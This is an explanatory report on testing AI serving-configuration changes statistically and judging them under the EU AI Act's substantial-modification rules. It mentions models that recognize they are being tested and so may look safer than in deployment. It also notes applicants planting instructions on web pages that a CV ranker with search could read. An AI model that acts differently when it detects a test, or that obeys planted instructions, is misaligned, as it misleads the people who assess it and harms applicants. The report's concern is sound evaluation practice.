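Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

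Rounding alone would give the same answer each time if the order of the additions never changed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets an identical result every time. The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be fully repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch a request lands in. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that ordinary serving software produced 80 different completions when it ran one prompt 1,000 times. Software rewritten to add in the same order whatever the batch size produced only one completion, but ran more slowly.

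These differences are tiny and change the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choices when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. In one 16-bit format, the choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other at all 62. In bfloat16, which is less precise, it changed at 320 steps, or about 1%.

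But one changed token can change the rest of an answer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, an 80-token answer will more likely than not contain at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

Most such differences are harmless changes of wording, but they can also affect scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On the larger MATH500 set it was about one point. In 32-bit arithmetic the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. The models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025,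 so the figures may not carry over to current systems, but the same mechanism applies. If an operator changes a prompt and the score on 30 problems drops by five points, the cause could be a difference in batch size between the two runs.

A test can also miss the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on their model's scores at an input length of 512 tokens, but disturbed 54% of steps at 384 tokens and a batch size of 16. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that the system was repeatable.

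Before comparing the new configuration with the old one, the operator should run the old one twice on the same prompts, under roughly normal load, and treat the disagreement between the two runs as the noise level. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above zero, reported with error bars, or 32-bit arithmetic if only one run is feasible. Safety tests need the same care as accuracy tests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a test for whether batching alone changes a refusal into an answer, which is most likely for prompts where the model was close to both refusing and answering.

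### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the assessed system fails on 2% of prompts and its operator wants to serve it at lower precision. The operator can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the failure rate at lower precision is higher by less than a fixed margin, Δ, set here at one percentage point. The test uses a margin because no test can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal.

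The sample size depends on two risks. The operator accepts a 5% chance of passing a setting that is really a full point worse, and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of passing one that is really as good as the old. On the normal curve these correspond to z-values of 1.645 and 0.842. If each version gets its own random sample of independent prompts and both fail at a rate p, the number of prompts needed per version is:

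n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With p = 0.02 and Δ = 0.01, this gives 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 2,400 prompts per version. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 9,700. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter error rate of 2.5%, which would raise the original 2,400 to about 3,100.

After the test, the operator computes the difference in failure rates and adds 1.645 standard errors to get an upper limit. The change passes if this limit is below the margin. Suppose the old setting fails 48 times in 2,400 and the new one 55 times. The difference is 0.29 points and the upper limit is 0.98 points, so the change just passes. If the new setting fails 60 times instead, the difference is 0.5 points and the upper limit is 1.2 points, so the change does not pass.

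An ordinary significance test would find "no significant difference" in the second case too. Failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) rightly insists. A small enough test will miss almost any difference, yet developers often treat "no significant difference" as reassurance.

Real comparisons can be inconclusive for the same reason. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared 4-bit versions of coding models with the highest-precision versions available, on 542 tasks with a margin of three points. The 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly missed, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Their 4-bit versions may well be good enough, but 542 tasks were too few to tell.

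For rare, serious failures, the operator may instead need an upper limit on the failure rate itself. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A system that fails on average once in 200 uses would pass such a test more than one time in five.

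Zhao proposes writing approvals in this form. In an illustrative example, an operator accepts a customer-support system for billing disputes only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. This requires at least 119 conversations if none has a serious failure, and more if any does. The approval also states how long it lasts and which changes end it, so the operator knows in advance which changes require re-assessment.

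### Running the same prompts on both versions

Both versions can usually answer the same prompts, and this often makes the test much cheaper. Some prompts are hard for any version and some are easy for all of them, and neither kind helps to tell two versions apart. Only prompts on which exactly one version fails carry information about the difference. Let ψ be the share of such prompts. If the two true failure rates are equal, the number of prompts needed is:

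n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ψ / Δ²

If the two versions failed independently, ψ would be 2p(1 − p), or 3.9%, and the test would again need about 2,400 prompts. But versions that share trained weights tend to fail on the same prompts. If they disagree on only 1% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough, each run on both versions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general form of this calculation that also works for graded scores.

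A sample of 620 would contain only about six informative prompts, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, so a careful operator would use an exact method or run more prompts. Noise also raises ψ. If the old version's results differ between runs on 2% of prompts, the new version's results will probably differ from the old version's at least as often, and the sample has to be larger. Running the old version twice therefore also shows how large the test needs to be.

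All these formulas assume independent prompts. An operator who writes ten versions of each of 240 questions has 2,400 prompts, but they provide much less evidence than 2,400 independent ones. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,400 prompts are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends the non-inferiority test to such clustered data.

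If a change passes, the operator can keep relying on the old finding and file the result with the new configuration. If the result is inconclusive, the operator should run a larger test or keep the old setting. If the change clearly fails, the operator should drop it or start a fuller assessment. Each test should compare the new configuration with the one the assessor examined, not just with the previous version, because small losses can each pass on their own and still add up to a large one.

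### MasterControl's pipeline

*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) describes Runway, a tool that MasterControl built to check serving configurations before release. MasterControl supplies quality-management software to more than 1,200 companies in the life sciences and other regulated industries. An engineer lists the settings to compare, and Runway turns them into a grid of tests. An unmodified NVIDIA program takes the measurements, and Runway checks them against a numbered file of limits, such as the time within which 95% of requests must finish. It returns a pass, a partial pass or a fail, and stores that verdict with the configuration and the limits that applied, so an auditor can later look up why a setting went live.

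Test results can depend heavily on a single condition, such as the number of simultaneous requests. Akre and colleagues compared two serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, at their default settings. TensorRT-LLM handled 35% more traffic with one request at a time, but vLLM handled 19% more with 100 simultaneous requests. The team also tried speculative decoding, a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. On vLLM, it more than doubled throughput for single requests but cut it by 20% with 64 simultaneous requests. A company that tested at only one load could have chosen either program, depending on the load it tested.

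Runway covers only part of what re-assessment requires. It tests speed and cost but not the quality of answers, so a faster setting that gave worse medical advice could pass. It also measures each combination only once, without error bars. To save time, it reuses stored results when a new request appears to match an old one, but this check ignores the serving program's own settings. An engineer who changes one of those settings has to give the run a new name. If the engineer forgets, Runway can return the old configuration's results for the new one, a mistake that a configuration record should prevent.

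### The admission gate for credit agents

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* examines the quality of decisions in a simulated credit pipeline that screens customers' owners for sanctions and similar concerns. Partway through the simulation, the supervisor's interpretation of the rules changes and the old screen starts to flag too many people. An automatic process then proposes changes to the agent's instructions and logic, but the weights stay fixed throughout.

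Each proposal must pass two tests on past cases. It must reduce the type of error that prompted it, with the 95% confidence interval for the reduction entirely above zero, and it must make no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. The gate records the result before any change goes live.

Over 90 simulated runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on cases held back for checking. A simpler rule used in place of the gate, which accepted any change that reduced visible errors, admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 runs the screen ended up missing more than 10% of the people it should have flagged.

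The simpler rule failed because analysts reviewed everyone the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so the operator could see the false alarms but not most of the misses. Flagging fewer people therefore looked like an improvement. In one case, a proposal to ignore formal designations removed 287 false alarms and added only four. The gate rejected it because it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong. Many real operators also see false alarms more easily than misses, since customers complain far more readily about a refused loan or a blocked answer than about something the system let through.

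The gate also rejected correct changes. When the past cases still carried labels from the old interpretation, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly correct. Someone has to relabel those cases under the new rule before testing a response to it. The 0.5% tolerance was also too strict for the largest changes, and in the hardest setting it blocked the correct repair in half the runs. A 1% tolerance let the repair through every time and admitted nothing harmful.

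The evidence is limited because all the data were synthetic, and neither the agent nor the process proposing changes was a language model. The cases held back for checking came from the same stream as the test cases, so a clean record on them was to be expected. The comparison with the simpler rule is more informative. The gate would also need adjusting for ordinary cost-saving changes, because it requires an improvement and would reject nearly every move to lower precision, however harmless. Replacing the first condition with a non-inferiority test would fix this.

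### How the procedure fails

An operator who follows every step can still reach the wrong answer, probably most often because the test set does not resemble actual use. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. With the same model and settings, a service would average about 84% if four-fifths of its work resembled the easier test, and about 62% if only one-fifth did. The wording of test prompts also matters, as Zhao cites a finding that reformatting prompts without changing their meaning moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test set built to find faults is full of hard cases and does not show how often users will meet them.

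Testing only at low effort is a specific case of the same error. AISI found much longer time horizons at higher token budgets. The operator should test at the highest effort setting that anyone can select, and MasterControl's results suggest also testing at the highest load.

Choosing the margin after seeing the result defeats the purpose of having one. The new setting with 60 failures missed a one-point margin but would have passed a margin of 1.5 points, and a tester could easily find a reason to accept 1.5. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* requires testers to set the margin before they see the data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice. Repeating a failed test until it passes has a similar effect. A setting that is truly a point worse has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The credit experiment's looser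 tolerance is a sensible starting point for the next change, but loosening the tolerance to admit the change under review would in effect remove the gate.

Some models also recognize that they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns has become more common. Two configurations can still be compared if the model recognizes the test equally often under both and reacts in the same way. But a larger reasoning budget gives the model more room to work out that a scenario is artificial, and a new system prompt may make the test look more or less like real use. The new configuration could then appear safer only because the model recognized the test more often. Replaying real, anonymized requests makes tests harder to recognize, and the operator can also check how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested under each configuration. If the rates differ much, the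 operator should not treat a passing result as evidence of how the model will behave in deployment.

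## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act: the substantial modification test

Tests can show an operator how much a system has changed, but the operator still has to find out whether the law attaches any consequence to the change. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Read together, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) come down to four questions:

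1. Is the system high-risk?
2. Did the change come after the system's release?
3. Was it absent from what the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment?
4. Does it affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it?

A change is a substantial modification only if all four answers are yes. The definition does not refer to weights, training or computation, so the same test applies to a rewritten system prompt as to a retrained model.

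Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines the test in detail. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The members are not responsible for its contents, but companies like these would benefit if few changes met the test.

### Which systems and which changes

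A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their experience and skills almost certainly profiles them.

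A general-purpose chat assistant is usually not high-risk, so it has no conformity assessment to compare a change against. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who gives it a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE's example is a company that builds a recruiting tool on a licensed assistant, using a prompt template that returns a ranked shortlist. The new purpose triggers the duties, even if the technical work amounts to one prompt. CERRE finds it much less clear whether the same applies when HR staff start using a general assistant on their computers to summarize and compare CVs. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

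Release is the first supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, or its supply to a user for first use. It is normally easy to date, but A/B tests, in which a provider sends a random share of users to a new version, are harder to classify. CERRE notes that such a test could be research and development on the new version or deployment of a modified system. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a separate route for real-world testing, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people affected. A vendor that tries a new prompt on 5% of real job applications without telling the applicants would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on the research exemption.

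### Changes the provider planned for

To determine whether a change was foreseen or planned, the provider has to check the technical documentation from its initial conformity assessment. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, this documentation must include, where applicable, a detailed description of changes the provider has determined in advance and the technical means of keeping the system compliant as they happen. A change described there should not be a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) covers only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".

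Lawyers can dispute whether the exemption for pre-determined changes covers every system. Under the second sentence of Article 43(4), pre-determined and documented changes are not substantial modifications in systems that "continue to learn" after release. Most products built on language models do not learn in this sense, because their weights stay fixed until the next version. On a narrow reading, only systems that continue to learn qualify for the exemption. Otherwise the sentence would be redundant, since the definition of substantial modification already excludes the same changes.

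The wider reading is stronger. The definition excludes any planned change, whether or not the system learns, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification as defined. Article 13 requires instructions for use to list any pre-determined changes, and neither it nor Annex IV limits these to learning systems. The disputed sentence still has a function on this reading, because nobody decides on each change when a system adapts by itself, and it would otherwise be unclear whether the provider had "planned" any of them. CERRE treats planning and continuous learning as two separate routes, and says that a vendor's own recalibration of a hospital risk model under a pre-declared plan would probably not be a substantial modification. No court has ruled on the question, because the obligations do not apply yet.

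A provider still has to decide how much detail the plan needs. If the plan says only that customers may change any setting, the provider has foreseen the changes without assessing them. CERRE stresses, for learning systems, that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and the same logic applies to a fixed model. For a shortlist cut-off, a convincing plan would give a range, say 0.3 to 0.6, report error rates at several points within it and for different groups of applicants, and name who may change the setting. Temperature and reasoning budgets also have natural ranges, but prompts do not, because nobody can test every possible wording. For prompts, a provider can at most plan a procedure, for example by allowing edits to the section on tone, freezing the section on selection criteria, and rerunning a fixed set of tests after each edit. It remains an open question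 whether a change is "planned" when only the procedure for making it is known in advance.

CERRE points out that the scope of the first assessment also determines who is responsible for compliance later. A vendor that assesses only its default settings saves money on testing, but any customer who changes a setting then risks taking on the duties of a provider.

The same product may also run in many configurations at once. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, by Andrea Ferrario, argues that the Act contains no test for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same system. The paper gives the example of two face-recognition systems that one vendor offers to two airports. They use the same open-source models and passed identical tests, but the vendor has optimized one to run faster and charges more for it. The authorities regard them as the same device because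 passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same if they do the same job, have to meet the same requirements, and meet them equally well. Whether speed matters then depends on whether it was one of the requirements.

Suppose a vendor has sold one CV-ranking product to fifty employers, each with its own cut-off and prompt. One set of evidence can cover all fifty configurations if they fall within what the vendor assessed, but the vendor cannot assume that it extends to customers whose configurations fall outside, even though they bought the same product.

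### What it means to affect compliance

The relevant requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act and cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 3(23) applies if a change "affects" compliance with them, but the Act does not define "affects".

Taken literally, the test covers any effect on compliance, however small and whether good or bad. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this literal reading, since it refers to a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On that reading, almost all the sample changes would need a new assessment, as would many routine updates to serving software.

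A change can affect compliance even if the system still complies afterwards. If only changes that made a system stop complying counted, providers would have to repeat the assessment only for systems that were bound to fail it.

A workable reading between these two is that a change affects compliance when the evidence from the original assessment no longer shows that the system meets a requirement. Article 15 helps apply this reading because it requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If a vendor has declared that its tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants, and a careful test at lower numerical precision gives 8.1%, the declaration still holds. If the test gives 12%, someone has to reassess whether the system is accurate enough.

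European product law offers some support for ignoring trivial changes and improvements. Recital 128 places substantial modification within a concept that product law already uses, and the Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, its general guide to EU product rules, explains that concept. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if three conditions hold:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
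- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
- someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. A change that only made a system safer would not be a substantial modification, because it would not raise the risk. But the Blue Guide is not binding, and its test differs from the Act's in at least one respect. Under Article 3(23), a change of purpose is enough on its own, even if the risk has not risen.

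Few changes improve a system in every respect. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 800 of them under 50 and 200 older. The old setting wrongly rejects 8% of each group, or 80 people. A new setting wrongly rejects 42 of the younger applicants and 28 of the older ones. A vendor that looked only at the total would report an improvement, from 80 to 70, even though the rate for older applicants had risen from 8% to 14%.

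Ferrario's other example shows that accuracy measurements can also miss problems with other requirements. A hospital's triage system has to cope with an outbreak that mainly affects older patients, so its provider retrains the model, adds constraints to protect them, and adds explanations of what would have changed each patient's priority. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations are nearly the same for every patient, so doctors cannot use them when they talk to families. The provider insists the system is the same, while many clinicians want a full re-assessment. On Ferrario's account, it is a new system unless the provider had planned the changes, because the standards it is meant to meet have changed.

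Ferrario proposes a function that combines how well a system meets each of its standards into one overall level, so that a minor drop in accuracy need not make it a new system. This suits the Act poorly because a high-risk system has to meet each requirement separately, so a gain in accuracy cannot make up for a loss of human oversight.

CERRE proposes three questions for official guidance: whether the change adds functions that bring new or greater risks, whether it significantly affects the system's performance at its task, and whether it significantly affects properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The last two questions depend on the word "significantly", which does not appear in Article 3(23). The qualifier is sensible because two runs of an unchanged system can give different results, and if a legal test counted such differences, no change would be too small to qualify.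 A provider has a good basis for claiming that compliance is unaffected if it sets the margin of acceptable difference before testing and checks results for the groups of people most at risk as well as the average.

### The consequence of a substantial modification

A substantially modified system is legally a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if only its current user will keep using it. For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the assessment under Annex VI without an outside body. It checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process, and then signs a declaration of conformity. For many medical devices and some biometric systems, an independent organization called a notified body must be involved, which costs more and takes longer.

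The Blue Guide reduces the work in both cases. A manufacturer has to update the documentation only where the modification affects it, and need not repeat tests or produce new documents for other aspects. For example, a vendor that adds a web tool to a CV ranker may be able to keep its evidence on logging while it tests accuracy and security again. With AI systems, it is hard to tell which aspects are unaffected. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code looked stylistic but made the models worse at programming. A provider that wants to reuse an old result therefore needs some evidence, often from a small test, that the result still holds after the change.

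If someone other than the provider makes the substantial modification, Article 25(1)(b) makes that party the provider of the modified system, so an employer could take on a software vendor's obligations. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this duty more specific. The vendor must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, and it can now be fined if it refuses. The duty does not apply to vendors that have clearly ruled out changing their system into a high-risk one, but this exception seems unlikely to help a vendor whose product is already high-risk.

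When a change is not a substantial modification, the provider must still keep its technical documentation up to date and monitor the system in use, but the people who rely on the system may not learn of the change. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that many permitted changes, including changes to thresholds and interfaces, alter how users ought to interpret a system's output. For example, a recruiter who has learned over months what a score of 0.6 usually means may keep relying on that interpretation after an update has made it wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes above a set level of importance, because a notice about every update would overwhelm them.

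### CERRE's recruitment example

A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills, and the vendor has completed a conformity assessment for that purpose. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion as well. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE concludes that these changes, which alter the system's purpose and introduce new data and functions, are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

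CERRE then gives four variants in which less changes:

- the retailer uses the system for outside applicants to all its jobs;
- it regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications;
- it adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own configuration interface;
- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

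The third case changes only the configuration. The "scoring weights" are how much each criterion, such as experience or qualifications, counts towards the ranking. They are separate from the model's trained weights, which do not change. CERRE observes that adjusting the scoring weights can alter the system's risks while its code and training data stay the same. It does not decide the case, and later lists it among the questions that official guidance should answer.

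A hypothetical example shows why the test is hard to apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are qualified. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system shortlists 250 people, including 150 of the qualified ones. With a cut-off of 0.3, it shortlists 450, including 185 of the qualified ones. Lowering the cut-off reduces the share of qualified applicants the system misses from 25% to 7.5%, but raises the share of unqualified applicants it lets through from 12.5% to 33%. Recruiters also have 200 more CVs to read and may give each one less attention, which would weaken human oversight.

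Article 3(23) refers to what the provider foresaw in the conformity assessment. The retailer's best argument is that the vendor supplied the slider and so must have expected customers to use it, but this does not prove that anyone assessed the slider's full range. If the vendor tested cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.6, the retailer can use 0.3 without making a substantial modification. If the vendor tested only 0.5, the same change may be a substantial modification, and the retailer may have become a provider without knowing it. A careful vendor would lock the control to the range it has tested and record that range in the instructions.

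To make such cases easier to decide, CERRE suggests that guidance distinguish four layers at which a change can alter a system's risks. Changes to the model include fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Changes at the system level include new tools, data sources and scaffolding, and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". Changes to safeguards include reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds. Organizational changes include new arrangements for human oversight.

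The typology is helpful because it lists prompts and filters alongside fine-tuning as possible causes of a substantial modification, which many engineers would not expect. However, none of its layers includes temperature, numerical precision or the reasoning budget. They also omit ordinary decision thresholds, unless these count as safety thresholds, even though CERRE's own example depends on an ordinary decision threshold.

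CERRE also wants the Commission to publish indicative lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It wants them written for engineering and product teams as much as for lawyers. CERRE generally advises keeping routine changes outside the regime, perhaps with a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a large one. This advice warrants some caution because the paper's supporters include companies that update their systems frequently. The request for lists is easier to endorse because clear examples would also help regulators and lawyers for job applicants.

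### How two neighbouring regimes handle software changes

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance on that law distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they bring new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new routes of attack and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The law firm Linklaters notes that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. The European Commission announced the final guidance on July 27, 2026, in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding but contains 67 practical examples.

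The draft's approach supports the view that harmless improvements fall outside a very similar definition. CERRE thinks the AI Act should borrow the method but not the thresholds. This seems right, because a list of security risks would flag a new web tool but not a new cut-off that rejects more older applicants.

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published examples of significant and non-significant software changes to medical devices, linked by a decision flowchart that an engineer can follow without a lawyer. The group wrote the flowchart to determine whether a device certified under the old directives can stay on the market after a change without meeting the new regulation in full. It is therefore a closer model for the AI Act's own transitional rule for older systems than for Article 3(23).

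### The sample changes in a CV-ranking system

Suppose a vendor sells a system that reads a CV and a job description, writes a short assessment, gives a score between 0 and 1, and shortlists everyone above 0.5. An output filter withholds any assessment that refers to a protected characteristic such as age or religion. The vendor assessed only this configuration and planned no changes. It now makes each of the sample changes separately, after release and after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. The answer to each of the first three questions is yes, and the purpose stays the same, so the result in each case depends on whether the change affects compliance. The table gives the most likely answers on the middle reading of that phrase. The change to a sampling setting or decision threshold has two rows because this system has both a temperature and a cut-off.

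| Sample change | Requirements most at risk | Substantial modification? | Could the vendor have planned for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | Risk management, accuracy | Arguable: no for tone alone if tests confirm it, yes if selection criteria or a safeguard change | Partly, by freezing some sections |
| Temperature raised from 0.2 to 0.8 | Accuracy, robustness | Arguable, probably yes | Yes, with a tested range |
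| Cut-off lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 | Accuracy, human oversight | Arguable, probably yes if declared error rates no longer hold | Yes, with a tested range |
| Precision lowered to 4 bits | Accuracy, including for groups | Arguable, probably no if a case-by-case comparison passes | Yes, by testing both versions |
| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Accuracy, human oversight | Arguable, probably no if the same comparison passes | Yes, by testing at the highest budget |
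| Web search added | Risk management, cybersecurity | Clearly yes | Only for a specific tool that the vendor has tested |
| Output filter loosened | Risk management | Clearly yes, if the risk file relies on the filter | Yes, down to a tested minimum |

Web search is the clearest case because the system could now look up applicants' social media accounts, use information they never submitted, and confuse two people with the same name. An applicant could also plant instructions on a personal web page. As an example of a change that affects compliance, CERRE gives functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously.

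Loosening the filter is almost as clear a case, because the vendor would have listed the filter among its measures against discrimination. The risk assessment would then describe a protection that no longer exists in the same form. The case would be less clear if the filter only removed swear words.

Raising the temperature is hard to defend in a system that ranks people, even though the change looks minor. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. At a higher temperature, an applicant near the cut-off might score 0.47 on one run and 0.54 on the next, and so be rejected or shortlisted by chance. The vendor could average several runs, but that change would also need its own test.

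Whether lower precision or longer reasoning counts as a substantial modification depends mostly on what testing shows. Both may leave overall accuracy almost the same while changing the result for individual applicants, so the vendor should compare decisions case by case and for each group. A tenfold reasoning budget also produces much more text, which could make oversight harder for recruiters who check the system by reading its reasoning, even if the rankings improve. On the literal reading of "affects", both changes would need a new assessment whatever the tests found, and a cautious vendor might include them in its plan for that reason alone.

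Before its first assessment, the vendor could make most of the arguable cases clear by testing two precisions, a range of temperatures and cut-offs, and the largest reasoning budget it expects to use. This would take little work compared with arguing about each change afterwards.

### The position in December 2026

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but *Article 96* in its amended form sets no deadline. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidance, which includes them. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported the Commission's statement that the AI Office would develop several sets during 2026. CERRE was still waiting for the substantial modification guidelines in June, and they do not appear to have come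 out by early December.

Technical standards are late too. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirement that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, providers have no official benchmark for how accurate a CV ranker must be, or for how large a drop in accuracy would matter.

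A related document, the template for fundamental rights impact assessments, is further along. The Commission is collecting comments on it until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete this assessment before using the system and update it if relevant elements change. A configuration change could therefore require a deployer to update its assessment even if it does not require the provider to repeat the conformity assessment.

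The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including CV rankers, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers.

Systems released before the relevant date are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Recital 177 of the original Act equates significant change here with substantial modification. The preamble to the Omnibus is stricter in one place, where the exemption lasts only as long as the design "remains unchanged". Neither text settles whether a new prompt or cut-off is a change of design.

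A change can have greater regulatory consequences for these older systems than for new ones. An older system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider cannot argue that the change was planned in that assessment. If the change does count, the provider has to meet the high-risk requirements for the first time, with no earlier tests to reuse under the Blue Guide. A vendor with a CV ranker already on the market in December 2027 will have a strong reason not to change its settings, perhaps even when a change would make the system fairer.

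## General-purpose models under the EU AI Act: training thresholds and the Code of Practice

The language model inside a CV ranker falls under a separate part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Two tests under these rules could matter after a configuration change. The first is based on the amount of computation used in training, and determines which models and companies have the heaviest duties. Changing the configuration does not add to that amount. The second, from the voluntary Code of Practice, is whether a developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks still hold, and a configuration change can undermine those reasons.

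### The threshold for systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation up to date. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risk. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

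The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations count toward the Act's training thresholds. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Computation used to answer customers does not count, even though that wording could cover it, because the guidelines base the rule on Recital 111 of the Act, which refers to work done "prior to deployment". Inference used to produce training data can count. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts.

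Configuration can still affect how a model is classified. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the tools the model has access to. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the guidelines advise it to submit information such as expected tool use. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again after a substantial change in the facts behind the decision. A provider whose argument relied on the model having no tools would probably have to notify the Commission again before adding them.

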